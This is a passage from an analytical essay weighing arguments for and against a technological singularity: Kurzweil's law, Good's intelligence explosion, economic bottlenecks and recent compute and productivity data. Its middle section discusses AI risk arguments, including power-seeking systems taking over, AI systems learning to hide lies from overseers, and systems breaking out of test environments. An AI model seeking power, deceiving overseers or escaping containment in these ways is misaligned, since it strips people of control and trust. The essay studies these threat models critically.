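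The uncertainty largely disappears when an agent can gain almost absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney shows that this would tempt almost any agent of the kind he models, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt had very serious downsides. In a world with many powers of similar strength, he thinks the thesis may predict relatively little. Bostrom had likewise warned that rival superintelligences complicate the reasons for seizing resources in ways nobody fully understands. The singularity therefore somewhat strengthens the misalignment argument, because a sudden leap that leaves one system far ahead of everyone else could put near-absolute power within its reach.

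### Risks without a sudden leap

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out an argument that does not need the leap. It has six premises about the world by 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, that make plans, and that understand what they could gain from power.
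2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power and do enormous damage, for instance more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
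6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5 percent in 2021, and at more than 10 percent a year later. Such estimates are sensitive to small changes of opinion about each premise. If each premise has a probability of 61 percent, the combined probability is about 5 percent, and raising each to 68 percent roughly doubles it.

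Carlsmith supports the fourth premise with an analogy in which scientists breed chimpanzees that are much more intelligent than people, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees do not care about helping people, but they can design vaccines and devise winning military strategies. When a pandemic breaks out, there is enormous pressure to use them, and anyone who refuses falls behind competitors who use them. As people rely on the chimpanzees more and more, the chimpanzees get opportunities to seize power. Carlsmith thinks something similar could happen with misaligned AI systems, which people will find hard to resist using because they have proved so useful in testing.

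Carlsmith argues that many AI systems acting without coordination could together cause a catastrophe that none of them could cause alone. He thinks an intelligence explosion would make an important difference, but he does not assume one will happen.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even if AI systems make no coordinated attempt to gain it. It observes that economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human work. In the United States, payment for labour has made up around 60 percent of national income for more than a century. If AI does the work better, workers lose that income, have less to spend and can no longer strike. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens.

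Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on human oversight of every decision loses business to one that does not. The winners can spend their profits on influencing politics and public opinion. People might remain rich while the economy increasingly served purposes other than their own. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford to live. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough.

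Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would tolerate this scenario. He objects that it contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and none of the resistance that new technologies have historically met. He expects conflict over AI to slow, divert or even reverse its spread. The expectation of a technological singularity could itself cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

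Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance will tend to fail because, as people lose influence in the economy, they also lose it in politics and culture. This leaves them less able to resist just as they have more reason to. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, when people can still withhold their labour and governments still need their votes. It shows that the outcome is far from inevitable, though a violent social conflict over AI would not be a reassuring alternative.

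The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the dispute about rogue machines distracts from a larger danger, the power that superintelligence confers, whether people or machines use it. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows whether any exist, but if they do, machines that greatly speed up science could find them much sooner and help people without expert training use them.

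Some people would want to use a superintelligence to destroy humanity. Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, whose leaders tried to bring about the end of the world. Police found that the cult had enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed only dozens, largely because it carried them out badly. A superintelligence could give such a group the competence it lacks. A well-aligned one would refuse, but Nielsen expects armies, open-source groups and others to build versions without such limits. He also thinks much alignment research makes matters worse, because it makes AI products more attractive and so speeds up the race to build more powerful ones.

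His argument also applies to Kurzweil's merger. If the danger lies in what great intelligence makes possible, it doesn't matter whether that intelligence is in a machine or an enhanced brain, and enhancing everyone would put more people within reach of a recipe for ruin.

The best reply, which Nielsen discusses, is that societies usually solve such problems as they arise. They could screen orders for genetic material, for example, and use superintelligence for defence. One of his examples partly supports this reply. Scientists who had been working toward mirror bacteria, artificial organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, publicly gave up the work when they realised that natural immune systems might not recognise the bacteria. But those scientists were few, and they wanted to prevent harm. Such restraint is much harder to achieve when thousands of people can do the work,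 because it fails if even one of them refuses to stop.

### What each argument needs

The table compares these risk arguments with the two main accounts of the singularity. "Required" means the argument fails without the premise. "Strengthens" means the argument does not depend on the premise, but the premise would make the conclusion more likely or bring it about sooner.

| Argument | Technology accelerates by law | An intelligence explosion occurs | AI goals diverge from human ones | One system gains decisive power |
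|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's singularity | Required | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Good's explosion | Strengthens | Required (it is the conclusion) | Not needed | Not needed |
| Takeover (Bostrom) | Strengthens | Strengthens | Required | Required |
| Power-seeking (Carlsmith) | Strengthens | Strengthens | Required | Strengthens |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Strengthens | Not needed | Strengthens | Not needed |
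| Misuse (Nielsen) | Strengthens | Strengthens | Not needed | Not needed |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. Kurzweil's forecast does not need an intelligence explosion, because his dates come from a smooth curve. A very fast explosion would threaten the merger of humans and machines he predicts by leaving people behind, and diverging goals would threaten it too. In Bostrom's case, an explosion is the most natural way for one system to get far ahead, but not the only one. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, notes that a sudden leap does not require machines that improve themselves. It reports that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement by human engineers may produce large enough leaps first.

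Of the four risk arguments, only Bostrom's and Carlsmith's require AI systems to have the wrong goals. Solving the alignment problem would therefore defeat those two and leave the others largely intact. A world in which many companies and countries have equally powerful AI would be fairly safe from the takeover Bostrom describes, but more exposed to misuse and to the competition that drives gradual disempowerment.

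### Why speed still matters

Even the arguments that do not assume rapid progress become more worrying if progress is rapid, because people have less time to correct mistakes. Carlsmith expects "warning shots," in which early AI systems misbehave in ways that people notice and can stop, such as lying or breaking out of a test environment. If the most capable systems arrive soon afterwards, researchers and governments have little time to learn from these incidents.

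Suppose a government needs two years to turn a warning into an effective law. If AI capability doubles every sixteen months, the rate Kurzweil gives for computing price-performance, AI systems will be 2.8 times as capable when the law takes effect as they were when the warning came. If it doubles every month, as it might in an intelligence explosion, they will be about 17 million times as capable, and the law will have been written for systems that hardly resemble those in use.

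Even if progress is slow, people may still respond badly. Carlsmith points out that punishing a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable systems are better at foreseeing which misbehaviour people would catch, so warning signs may become rarer even though the problem remains.

Faster progress may also concentrate power. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival has systems about 30 percent more capable if capability doubles every sixteen months, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. With monthly doubling, that lead could give one company or machine the near-absolute power that, by Tarsney's analysis, almost any agent would find tempting. Rivals might prevent this by stealing the leader's methods or advancing just as quickly. Still, Kurzweil's smooth curve gives much less reason to expect a single dominant system than Good's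 intelligence explosion does.

If the law of accelerating returns is false, powerful AI may arrive later and give people longer to prepare, but most of the risk arguments still stand. Machines that took a century to develop could still have the wrong goals, replace human labour or help someone find a recipe for ruin. If the law is true, it supports the first of Carlsmith's six premises, that people will be able to build such systems by 2070, but gives little support to the other five. A curve of computing power cannot show what goals a machine will have or whether people will be able to stop it. Thorstad therefore treats the argument from power-seeking and the singularity hypothesis as separate grounds for concern about AI, and criticises them in separate papers.

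## The case that there will be no singularity

Most sceptics accept that technology improves and that machines may one day match people, but they doubt that progress will accelerate for long enough to end human affairs as we know them. Kurzweil's argument requires decades of exponential growth across many technologies, while Good's requires only that AI improve itself quickly for a while, so an objection to one may not apply to the other. The arguments about the brain's complexity and about S-curves count mainly against Kurzweil's law. The rising cost of research and the effect of bottlenecks count against both, and the philosopher David Thorstad uses them to argue against an intelligence explosion.

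### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. According to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect human-level AI by 2045.

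They doubt the first route because of what they call the complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complex their theories become. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast a computer, which has billions of identical transistors, with the brain, where they say evolution shaped every structure for a particular job. They add, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". If so, each year of brain research achieves less than the one before, contrary to the law of accelerating returns. *Existential risk from AI*, a page of reading notes, quotes their view that a singularity might occur but will be "a very long time coming".

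The following week, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title he was paraphrasing, and had cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil usually answers objections about the brain's complexity by arguing that the genome is far too small to specify every structure separately, so much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns.

This is a good reply to the claim that every structure has its own design, but it does not show that the patterns are easy to understand. A short set of instructions can produce results that are extremely hard to explain. Biologists have had the human genome for more than twenty years and still cannot use it to work out how the brain works.

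AI developers have since avoided the problem by training systems on huge amounts of data, which is closer to Allen and Greaves's third route than to their first. Slow progress in brain research remains a difficulty for Kurzweil's law, which is supposed to hold for all technology, including brain science.

### Does every exponential turn into an S-curve?

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had studied accelerating change for about a decade when he reviewed Kurzweil's book. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he recalls that he once thought he had discovered the subject, and later kept his distance from its followers because he found them unscientific. His main objection is that every exponential in the real world is the early part of an S-curve.

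Kurzweil's admirers often speak of the "knee" of the curve, the stage at which growth begins to look explosive. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, argues that the knee comes when growth has reached at most about 13 percent of its ceiling. The algebra of the standard S-curve shows why a limit of this sort is plausible. When a quantity has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matched its early growth stands

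1/(1 − p)

times as high. At p = 0.13 that is 1.15, so the two curves are already 15 percent apart. The ceiling is then only 1/0.13, or 7.7, times the present level, which leaves room for about three more doublings. Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, likewise puts the remaining growth at roughly one order of magnitude. Kurzweil needs vastly more than that to reach a billion times all human intelligence.

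But the argument is weakened because nobody can estimate the ceiling from early data. By the same formula, the curves differ by a tenth of a percent at p = 0.001, and nobody can measure technology that precisely. Modis gets a low ceiling by assuming that growth is at the knee now, but an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so it has no knee.

Kurzweil agrees that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but replies that a new paradigm will take over when the old one is exhausted. He also thinks the final limit is very distant. Tyler Emerson, who defended him in the comments on John Q's *Singularity draft review* (2005), cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10^50 calculations per second. Kurzweil's formula gives 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 of computing in 2000. The gap is about 135 doublings, or 180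 years at his sixteen-month pace. Physical limits alone therefore won't stop this growth before 2045, though engineering limits and cost may stop it much sooner.

The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, that Kurzweil's doublings become absurd if taken literally. Bess considers a series in which progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, "and so on". If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 28 years, and progress becomes infinite in 2028. Kurzweil, however, assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Successive batches of progress, each equal to twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, then take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The first two intervals are close to Bess's, but the later ones shrink too slowly for progress to become infinite.

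Modis has also tried to test the two curves against events. In a book chapter, he calculates that the exponential pattern requires more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. His later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, adds that an exponential would have brought new "cosmic" milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he sees none. His S-curve predicts the next one around 2033, possibly as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

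This is the right kind of test, because the curves differ on dates that have already passed. But the result depends on what counts as a milestone, and including deep learning changes it. Modis's own forecast for the 2030s is also surprisingly close to Kurzweil's, and the two disagree mostly about what comes afterwards.

### Research gets harder

Each new paradigm also has to be discovered, and discoveries may be getting more expensive. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied this in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay would not look like more research. It follows from the definition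 that

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Moore's law suits this method because transistor counts have grown at such a steady rate. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports the finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. To keep the number of transistors doubling about every two years, the industry therefore needed about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. At a constant growth rate, that means research effort doubled roughly every decade.

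Research has also become less productive in fields other than chips. Thorstad cites a study that found that a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. In agriculture, rich countries raised their research spending by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Each dollar of research bought about half as much growth as before.

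Kurzweil can reply that his curves already account for research getting harder, since price-performance kept rising anyway. That is true of the curves, but it is evidence against his explanation for them. He says that each stage supplies better tools for the next, so a fixed number of researchers should achieve more and more. In chips, they achieved much less, and the industry compensated by hiring more researchers and spending more. Better tools surely helped, but the problems got harder faster than the tools improved. A country can't double its research workforce every decade forever unless something other than people does the research.

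AI might be that something, so this evidence is less decisive against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, so even a cleverer angler has a harder time catching the rest. He concludes that AI researchers would face diminishing returns too. He is probably right, but an explosion only needs research effort to grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty, and developers can copy a program much faster than universities can train a scientist. Whether effort would grow fast enough depends on the returns to research, r, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate when AI does the research.

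The writer Ramez Naam gives an example in which it would not. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, supposes that a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team, and that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. If the team's intelligence is 1, a designer of intelligence E can then build a machine of intelligence 2√E. The first AI has intelligence 2, and its successors reach

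2.83, 3.36, 3.67, …

The gains shrink from 41 percent to 19 and then 9 percent, and no machine passes an intelligence of 4. If difficulty rose only in proportion to intelligence, the designer could build a machine of intelligence 2E, and successive machines would reach 4, 8 and 16.

The result in this example depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured for intelligence. Each machine also gets only one attempt, for a fixed period, and cannot use what earlier machines learned. Real researchers build on earlier results and can keep working. Without those restrictions, the machines need not stop at 4, although each further gain may still take longer than the last.

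### Bottlenecks

Suppose a consultant writes reports that each take five hours of calculation and five hours of talking to the client. Computers halve the calculation time every two years, but the conversation still takes five hours.

| Year | Hours of calculation | Hours of conversation | Reports per week, relative to year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.60 |
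| 10 | 0.16 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 5 | 2.00 |

After twenty years, calculation is about a thousand times as fast, but the consultant produces only twice as many reports. Faster computers can barely help after year 10, because the conversation already takes up 97 percent of the time. This is an example of what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up.

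The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. According to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20 percent of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20 percent. Even that assumes people want twice as many manufactured goods, contracts and loans. If they want everything in the same proportions as before, and workers move where they are needed, output grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11 percent. With infinite productivity in those sectors, it would still grow by a factor of only 1/0.8, or 25 percent.

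The economist John Quiggin applied this kind of reasoning to Kurzweil more than twenty years ago. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, reprints his 2005 review because it already contained the analysis he wanted for the present debate about AI and growth. He could download shelves of other books in minutes, but he had waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to arrive by post, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship. A reader blamed publishing contracts for the delay, but that would only make the bottleneck legal instead of physical. Quiggin (2012), in *Singularity review repost*, also draws on a point the economist William Baumol made in the 1960s, observing that a haircut takes as long as it did a century ago, so a growing share of people work in services where productivity hardly rises.

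Quiggin accepted Moore's law and asked what a thousandfold increase in computing over twenty years would do to the economy. In one case, computers do mostly what they do now at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth fades away. In the other, digital methods take over more and more of the economy, and each sector they take over starts to improve as fast as computing does. This has already happened in communications, where, by Quiggin's account, productivity had grown by 4 or 5 percent a year for decades before growth jumped to 70 percent around 1990, at least for messages that could be sent digitally.

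Which case comes true depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. If the quantity they buy is proportional to p^(−ε), where p is the price and ε is the elasticity, their total spending is proportional to

p × p^(−ε) = p^(1 − ε)

If the price of computing falls by a factor of 1,024 (ten halvings), spending on computing shrinks to a quarter when the elasticity ε is 0.8, quadruples when ε is 1.2, and stays the same only when ε is 1. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge, since computing takes over the economy if ε is above 1 and dwindles to nothing if it is below. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above 1.

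Quiggin also suggested a reason why it might stay close to one. In weather forecasting, steady improvements in accuracy need exponential growth in computing. If most problems eventually become like that, an exponential fall in the price of computing will produce only linear progress. Quiggin (2026) returned to the subject in November in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He wrote that superintelligent agents would let AI take over the economy, and that otherwise AI would transform coding and mathematics but leave much else alone. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible, but said no one can tell for sure.

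Robin Hanson also doubts that such gains will spread far. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that a country could not get rich by training its people in mathematics and selling mathematical advice, because the world would not buy enough of it.

The obvious reply is that the remaining bottlenecks may not remain. If someone automates the consultant's conversations in year 10 on the same terms as the calculations, output starts doubling every two years. Charles Jones, one of the four economists who measured the rising cost of research, takes this possibility seriously. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and our economic future"), compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The weak links are the tasks that people still do, and they will hold growth back for a long time. But if AI eventually automates nearly all of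 them, he thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent at which American income per person has grown for 150 years. (Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the article.)

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They explain that 5 percent is very high, though Kurzweil's supporters may find it disappointing. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles the size of an economy in fifteen years, and growth of 16.6 percent makes it ten times as large in the same period. Double-digit growth would require rapid automation across the whole economy, buyers for all the extra output, and continued spending on what machines make rather than on whatever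 remains scarce. AI would also have to speed up research and not cause cyber attacks that destroy much of the gain.

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth once automation removes labour as a bottleneck. The economic argument is therefore strong against Kurzweil, who expects technology to transform nearly everything by 2045. It is much weaker against Good, because a superintelligence could exist even if some services, such as haircuts, still took as long as they do now.

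### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Bottlenecks can stop an intelligence explosion only if they lie inside AI research, and Thorstad argues that they do. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim that they will then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad begins with how strong that claim is. In a model that Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. As a warning, Thorstad cites world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to such growth and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would instead level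 off at about 11 billion by 2100. Because a hyperbola can fit past data very well and still be useless for predicting growth a few decades later, Thorstad wants strong evidence before he accepts another forecast of hyperbolic growth.

He then lists obstacles, any one of which is enough to slow the whole loop. If programmers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of those thousands of times more efficient overnight. The smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, and packing them more tightly makes chips overheat.

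But bottlenecks could slow the loop without stopping it. Developers can improve software on the chips they already have, so the factories don't have to keep up with every step. The outcome depends on how far AI can get before the slowest component holds it back, and that can't be estimated from the existence of bottlenecks alone.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, but few people would say they have. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In every field, the computing power applied had grown exponentially, but performance had improved only linearly.

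The chess result is weaker evidence against a singularity than it appears. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten. A program that gains points at a steady pace therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Whether progress counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chalmers's claim that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines has the same problem.

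Thorstad has two better objections to that claim, both aimed at Chalmers's example of Alan Turing, and both seem right. First, the example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries hadn't yet been made, so it can't show that the returns will hold up over many rounds. Second, some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability are different.

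Bostrom's argument has more detail. He writes the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of intelligence growth = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. An intelligence explosion follows if effort is high while recalcitrance stays low. One of Bostrom's examples of low recalcitrance is a computer copy of a human brain. The first copy would be very hard to make, but engineers could then quickly simplify it, run it faster or copy other people's brains. Another is a program trained on a small collection of texts, which might improve greatly if it read the whole Library of Congress.

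Thorstad finds such examples plausible but thinks Bostrom reads too much into them. New technologies often improve fast at first, and Bostrom concedes that copied brains may soon reach diminishing returns. A program would also gain less from reading the Library of Congress a second time. These examples give no reason to think the easy gains will continue through many rounds of improvement, as Bostrom's argument requires.

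Thorstad's objections put the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion, though he does not claim that one is physically impossible. The objections are strongest against the extreme versions, in which machines become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people within months. He allows that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. The danger that Carlsmith describes requires machines that outperform the best humans at science and strategy, and a fairly short jump might be enough to produce them.

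### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe a future without a singularity in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the world a great deal, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and people and organisations changing how they work, which can happen very slowly even when the methods improve very fast.

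Electric power is their main precedent. Factory owners at first gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came only after they redesigned the buildings and the work around many small motors, which took decades. Hospitals, courts and airlines have even stronger reasons to adopt AI slowly, because a mistake can kill someone or ruin a life.

Jones places this view at one end of a range, with rapid acceleration at the other, and expects the truth to lie between them. The usual objection is that AI spreads as software, through devices people already own, and may itself help organisations adapt. That could shorten the delay considerably, but regulators would still have to approve drugs and patients would still have to trust machines.

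The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would start. An AI company can use its own model for research the day the model is ready, without having to persuade a hospital board or retrain a workforce. Slow adoption elsewhere might delay most of the changes Kurzweil predicts for ordinary life but do very little to delay the intelligence explosion Good predicted.

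## Has technology accelerated as Kurzweil's law predicted?

Kurzweil attached numbers to his law in 2001, so it can now be tested against a quarter of a century of data. Computing has kept getting exponentially cheaper, as he expected, but more slowly than his formula predicts. He also expected economic growth to accelerate, and it has not done so.

### Computing power per dollar

By Kurzweil's fitted formula, $1,000 buys 10^10.69 calculations per second in 2005 and 10^16.03 in 2023. Over those 18 years, the computing that a dollar buys should therefore have grown by a factor of

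10^(16.03 − 10.69) = 10^5.34 ≈ 220,000

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil puts the actual gain since 2005 at about 11,200, after inflation. The other rows of this table are calculated from those two figures, with 2023 as the end year.

| 2005 to 2023 | Formula of 2001 | Kurzweil's figure in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 220,000 times | 11,200 times |
| Number of doublings | 17.8 | 13.5 |
| Average doubling time | 12 months | 16 months |
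| Growth per year | 98 percent | 68 percent |

Kurzweil writes in the same book that humanity has "kept on schedule for the Singularity". His formula predicted a gain of 11,200 by the start of 2019, so computing was about four years late, which is a respectable result for a forecast made two decades ahead.

The shape of the curve is a bigger problem for Kurzweil than the delay. Under the formula, the doubling time should have fallen from 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023. The actual average was 16 months. One average can't show whether the pace varied within the period, but it gives no sign that growth sped up. Plain exponential growth therefore fits his newer figure better than double exponential growth.

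The difference greatly affects long-range dates. Suppose the formula was right about 2005 and computing has doubled every 16 months since. Then $1,000 buys the capacity of one human brain in about 2029 instead of 2023, and the capacity of all human brains in about 2073 instead of 2049. Kurzweil's original threshold for 2045, a billion times all human intelligence, would cost about 50,000 times the $40 trillion that the formula implies for that year, far more than the world could pay.

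Kurzweil's 2024 book sets a lower threshold. He now expects people to extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045, and on the same assumptions a millionfold extension would cost roughly $200,000 per person. He has kept the date, although the calculation he first used to reach it no longer supports it.

An independent estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, suggests somewhat slower growth than Kurzweil reports. Epoch divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this ratio grew by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 percent. Kurzweil's 68 percent is just above that range, while his 2001 formula gives more than 110 percent a year by this time.

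Part of the gap arises because Kurzweil's graph shows the best price-performance achieved by each date, while Epoch averages over everything people bought. Most of the money went to Nvidia, whose chips carry high profit margins. The best chip in Epoch's data, a Google design, delivers about two and a half times as much computation per dollar as the average purchase at the end of 2025. But Epoch prices that chip at what Google pays its manufacturers, which makes it look better by comparison. Epoch also multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, so that a chip doesn't score higher just by calculating less precisely.

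Three years is also a short period for measuring a trend that moves in jumps. Price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Depending on which half of the period is measured, the law can appear to have failed or the formula can appear nearly right. A longer comparison is more reliable. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. That is 5.2 doublings in nine years, again about one every 20 months.

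The rate of improvement depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* cites an AI Impacts estimate that the price-performance of ordinary processors has historically doubled every 2.3 years. It gives a doubling time of 1.1 years for "Huang's law", which describes chip speed regardless of price.

Kurzweil could fairly argue that software should count too, since he chose price-performance over transistor counts to capture clever design. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that better software and algorithms often bring large speedups on the same hardware. Its figures also leave out electricity and cooling, which would lower the chips' performance per dollar. Faster software might bring total progress closer to what Kurzweil predicted, but his formula concerned calculations per second, and on that measure it was too optimistic.

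Outside computing, DNA sequencing is one of his best examples. The 2024 book reports that the cost of sequencing a person's genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent since 2005. The same money therefore buys about 33,000 times as much sequencing, or 15 doublings in 18 years, which is slightly faster than the improvement in computing. But exponential progress in handling information does not automatically carry over to the uses of that information. A billion dollars of drug research led to far fewer new drugs in the 2000s than in the 1950s.

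### The growth rate of the economy

In 2001 Kurzweil also applied the law to the economy, writing that the underlying rate of growth would "continue to double approximately every decade". As evidence, he cited American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which had grown by 1.6 percent a year until 1994 and by 2.4 percent a year after that. In one quarter of 2000 it grew at a rate of 5.3 percent. He thought the planners of Social Security, the American state pension, were incredibly naive to assume steady growth of 3.5 percent for the next fifty years.

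If productivity growth had started at 2.4 percent in 2000 and doubled every decade, it would have reached 4.8 percent in 2010, 9.6 percent in 2020 and about 14.5 percent in 2026. Official figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) show an average of 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, and 2.1 percent from then until the second quarter of 2026, which is also the average since 1947. At the measured rates, output per hour rose by about 37 percent between the end of 2007 and mid-2026, while under Kurzweil's rule it would have more than quadrupled.

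World output has not accelerated either. It has grown by roughly 3 percent a year since 2001, with deep recessions in 2009 and 2020. Kurzweil had expected recessions to become "shallow and short lived".

Productivity growth in the United States has picked up recently, but so far it has only returned to its average since 1947. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports much discussion of a productivity revival. Supporters of the law can point to the third quarter of 2025, when, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity grew at a rate of 5.2 percent, almost exactly the quarterly rate that impressed Kurzweil in 2000. But the earlier figure did not mark the start of an acceleration, so a similar figure 25 years later is weak evidence of one.

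In 2001, Kurzweil argued that official statistics miss much of the improvement in the quality of goods. He cited the economists Peter Klenow and Mark Bils, who estimated this improvement at 1.5 percent a year. The official method allowed for only 0.5 percent, so he thought the statistics understated progress by at least one percentage point a year. He may well have been right that growth was higher than reported, but a constant error of one point raises every year's growth equally and so produces no acceleration. For his forecast to hold, the error would need to have grown to about 12 points a year by 2026.

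He seems to have mistaken a few years of boom for the start of a steep exponential. Computing did get much cheaper afterwards, but this did not lead to faster growth, as one would expect from Quiggin's argument about bottlenecks.

The failure also affects the law itself, because growing budgets are one of its two feedbacks. American business output has grown by 2.5 percent a year since 2019. In such an economy, spending on one technology can grow exponentially only by taking a growing share of total spending.

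Most of the recent growth in AI computing power has come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's data, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, 16 times as much. Performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold over the same period, so the total computing power sold per quarter grew about fortyfold. Another 16-fold increase would bring spending to almost $4 trillion a year, so spending can't keep growing at this pace for long.

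### Milestones since the origin of life

Kurzweil's evidence that all of history has accelerated is his chart of milestones, in which the gaps between events shrink toward the present. Life began nearly four billion years ago, and complex cells appeared about two billion years later. The Web appeared about fifteen years after the personal computer, which was almost thirty years old when Kurzweil published the chart in 2005. In both cases, the gap is about half the age of the earlier event.

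When every gap is half the age of the event before it,

log(gap) = log(age) − log 2

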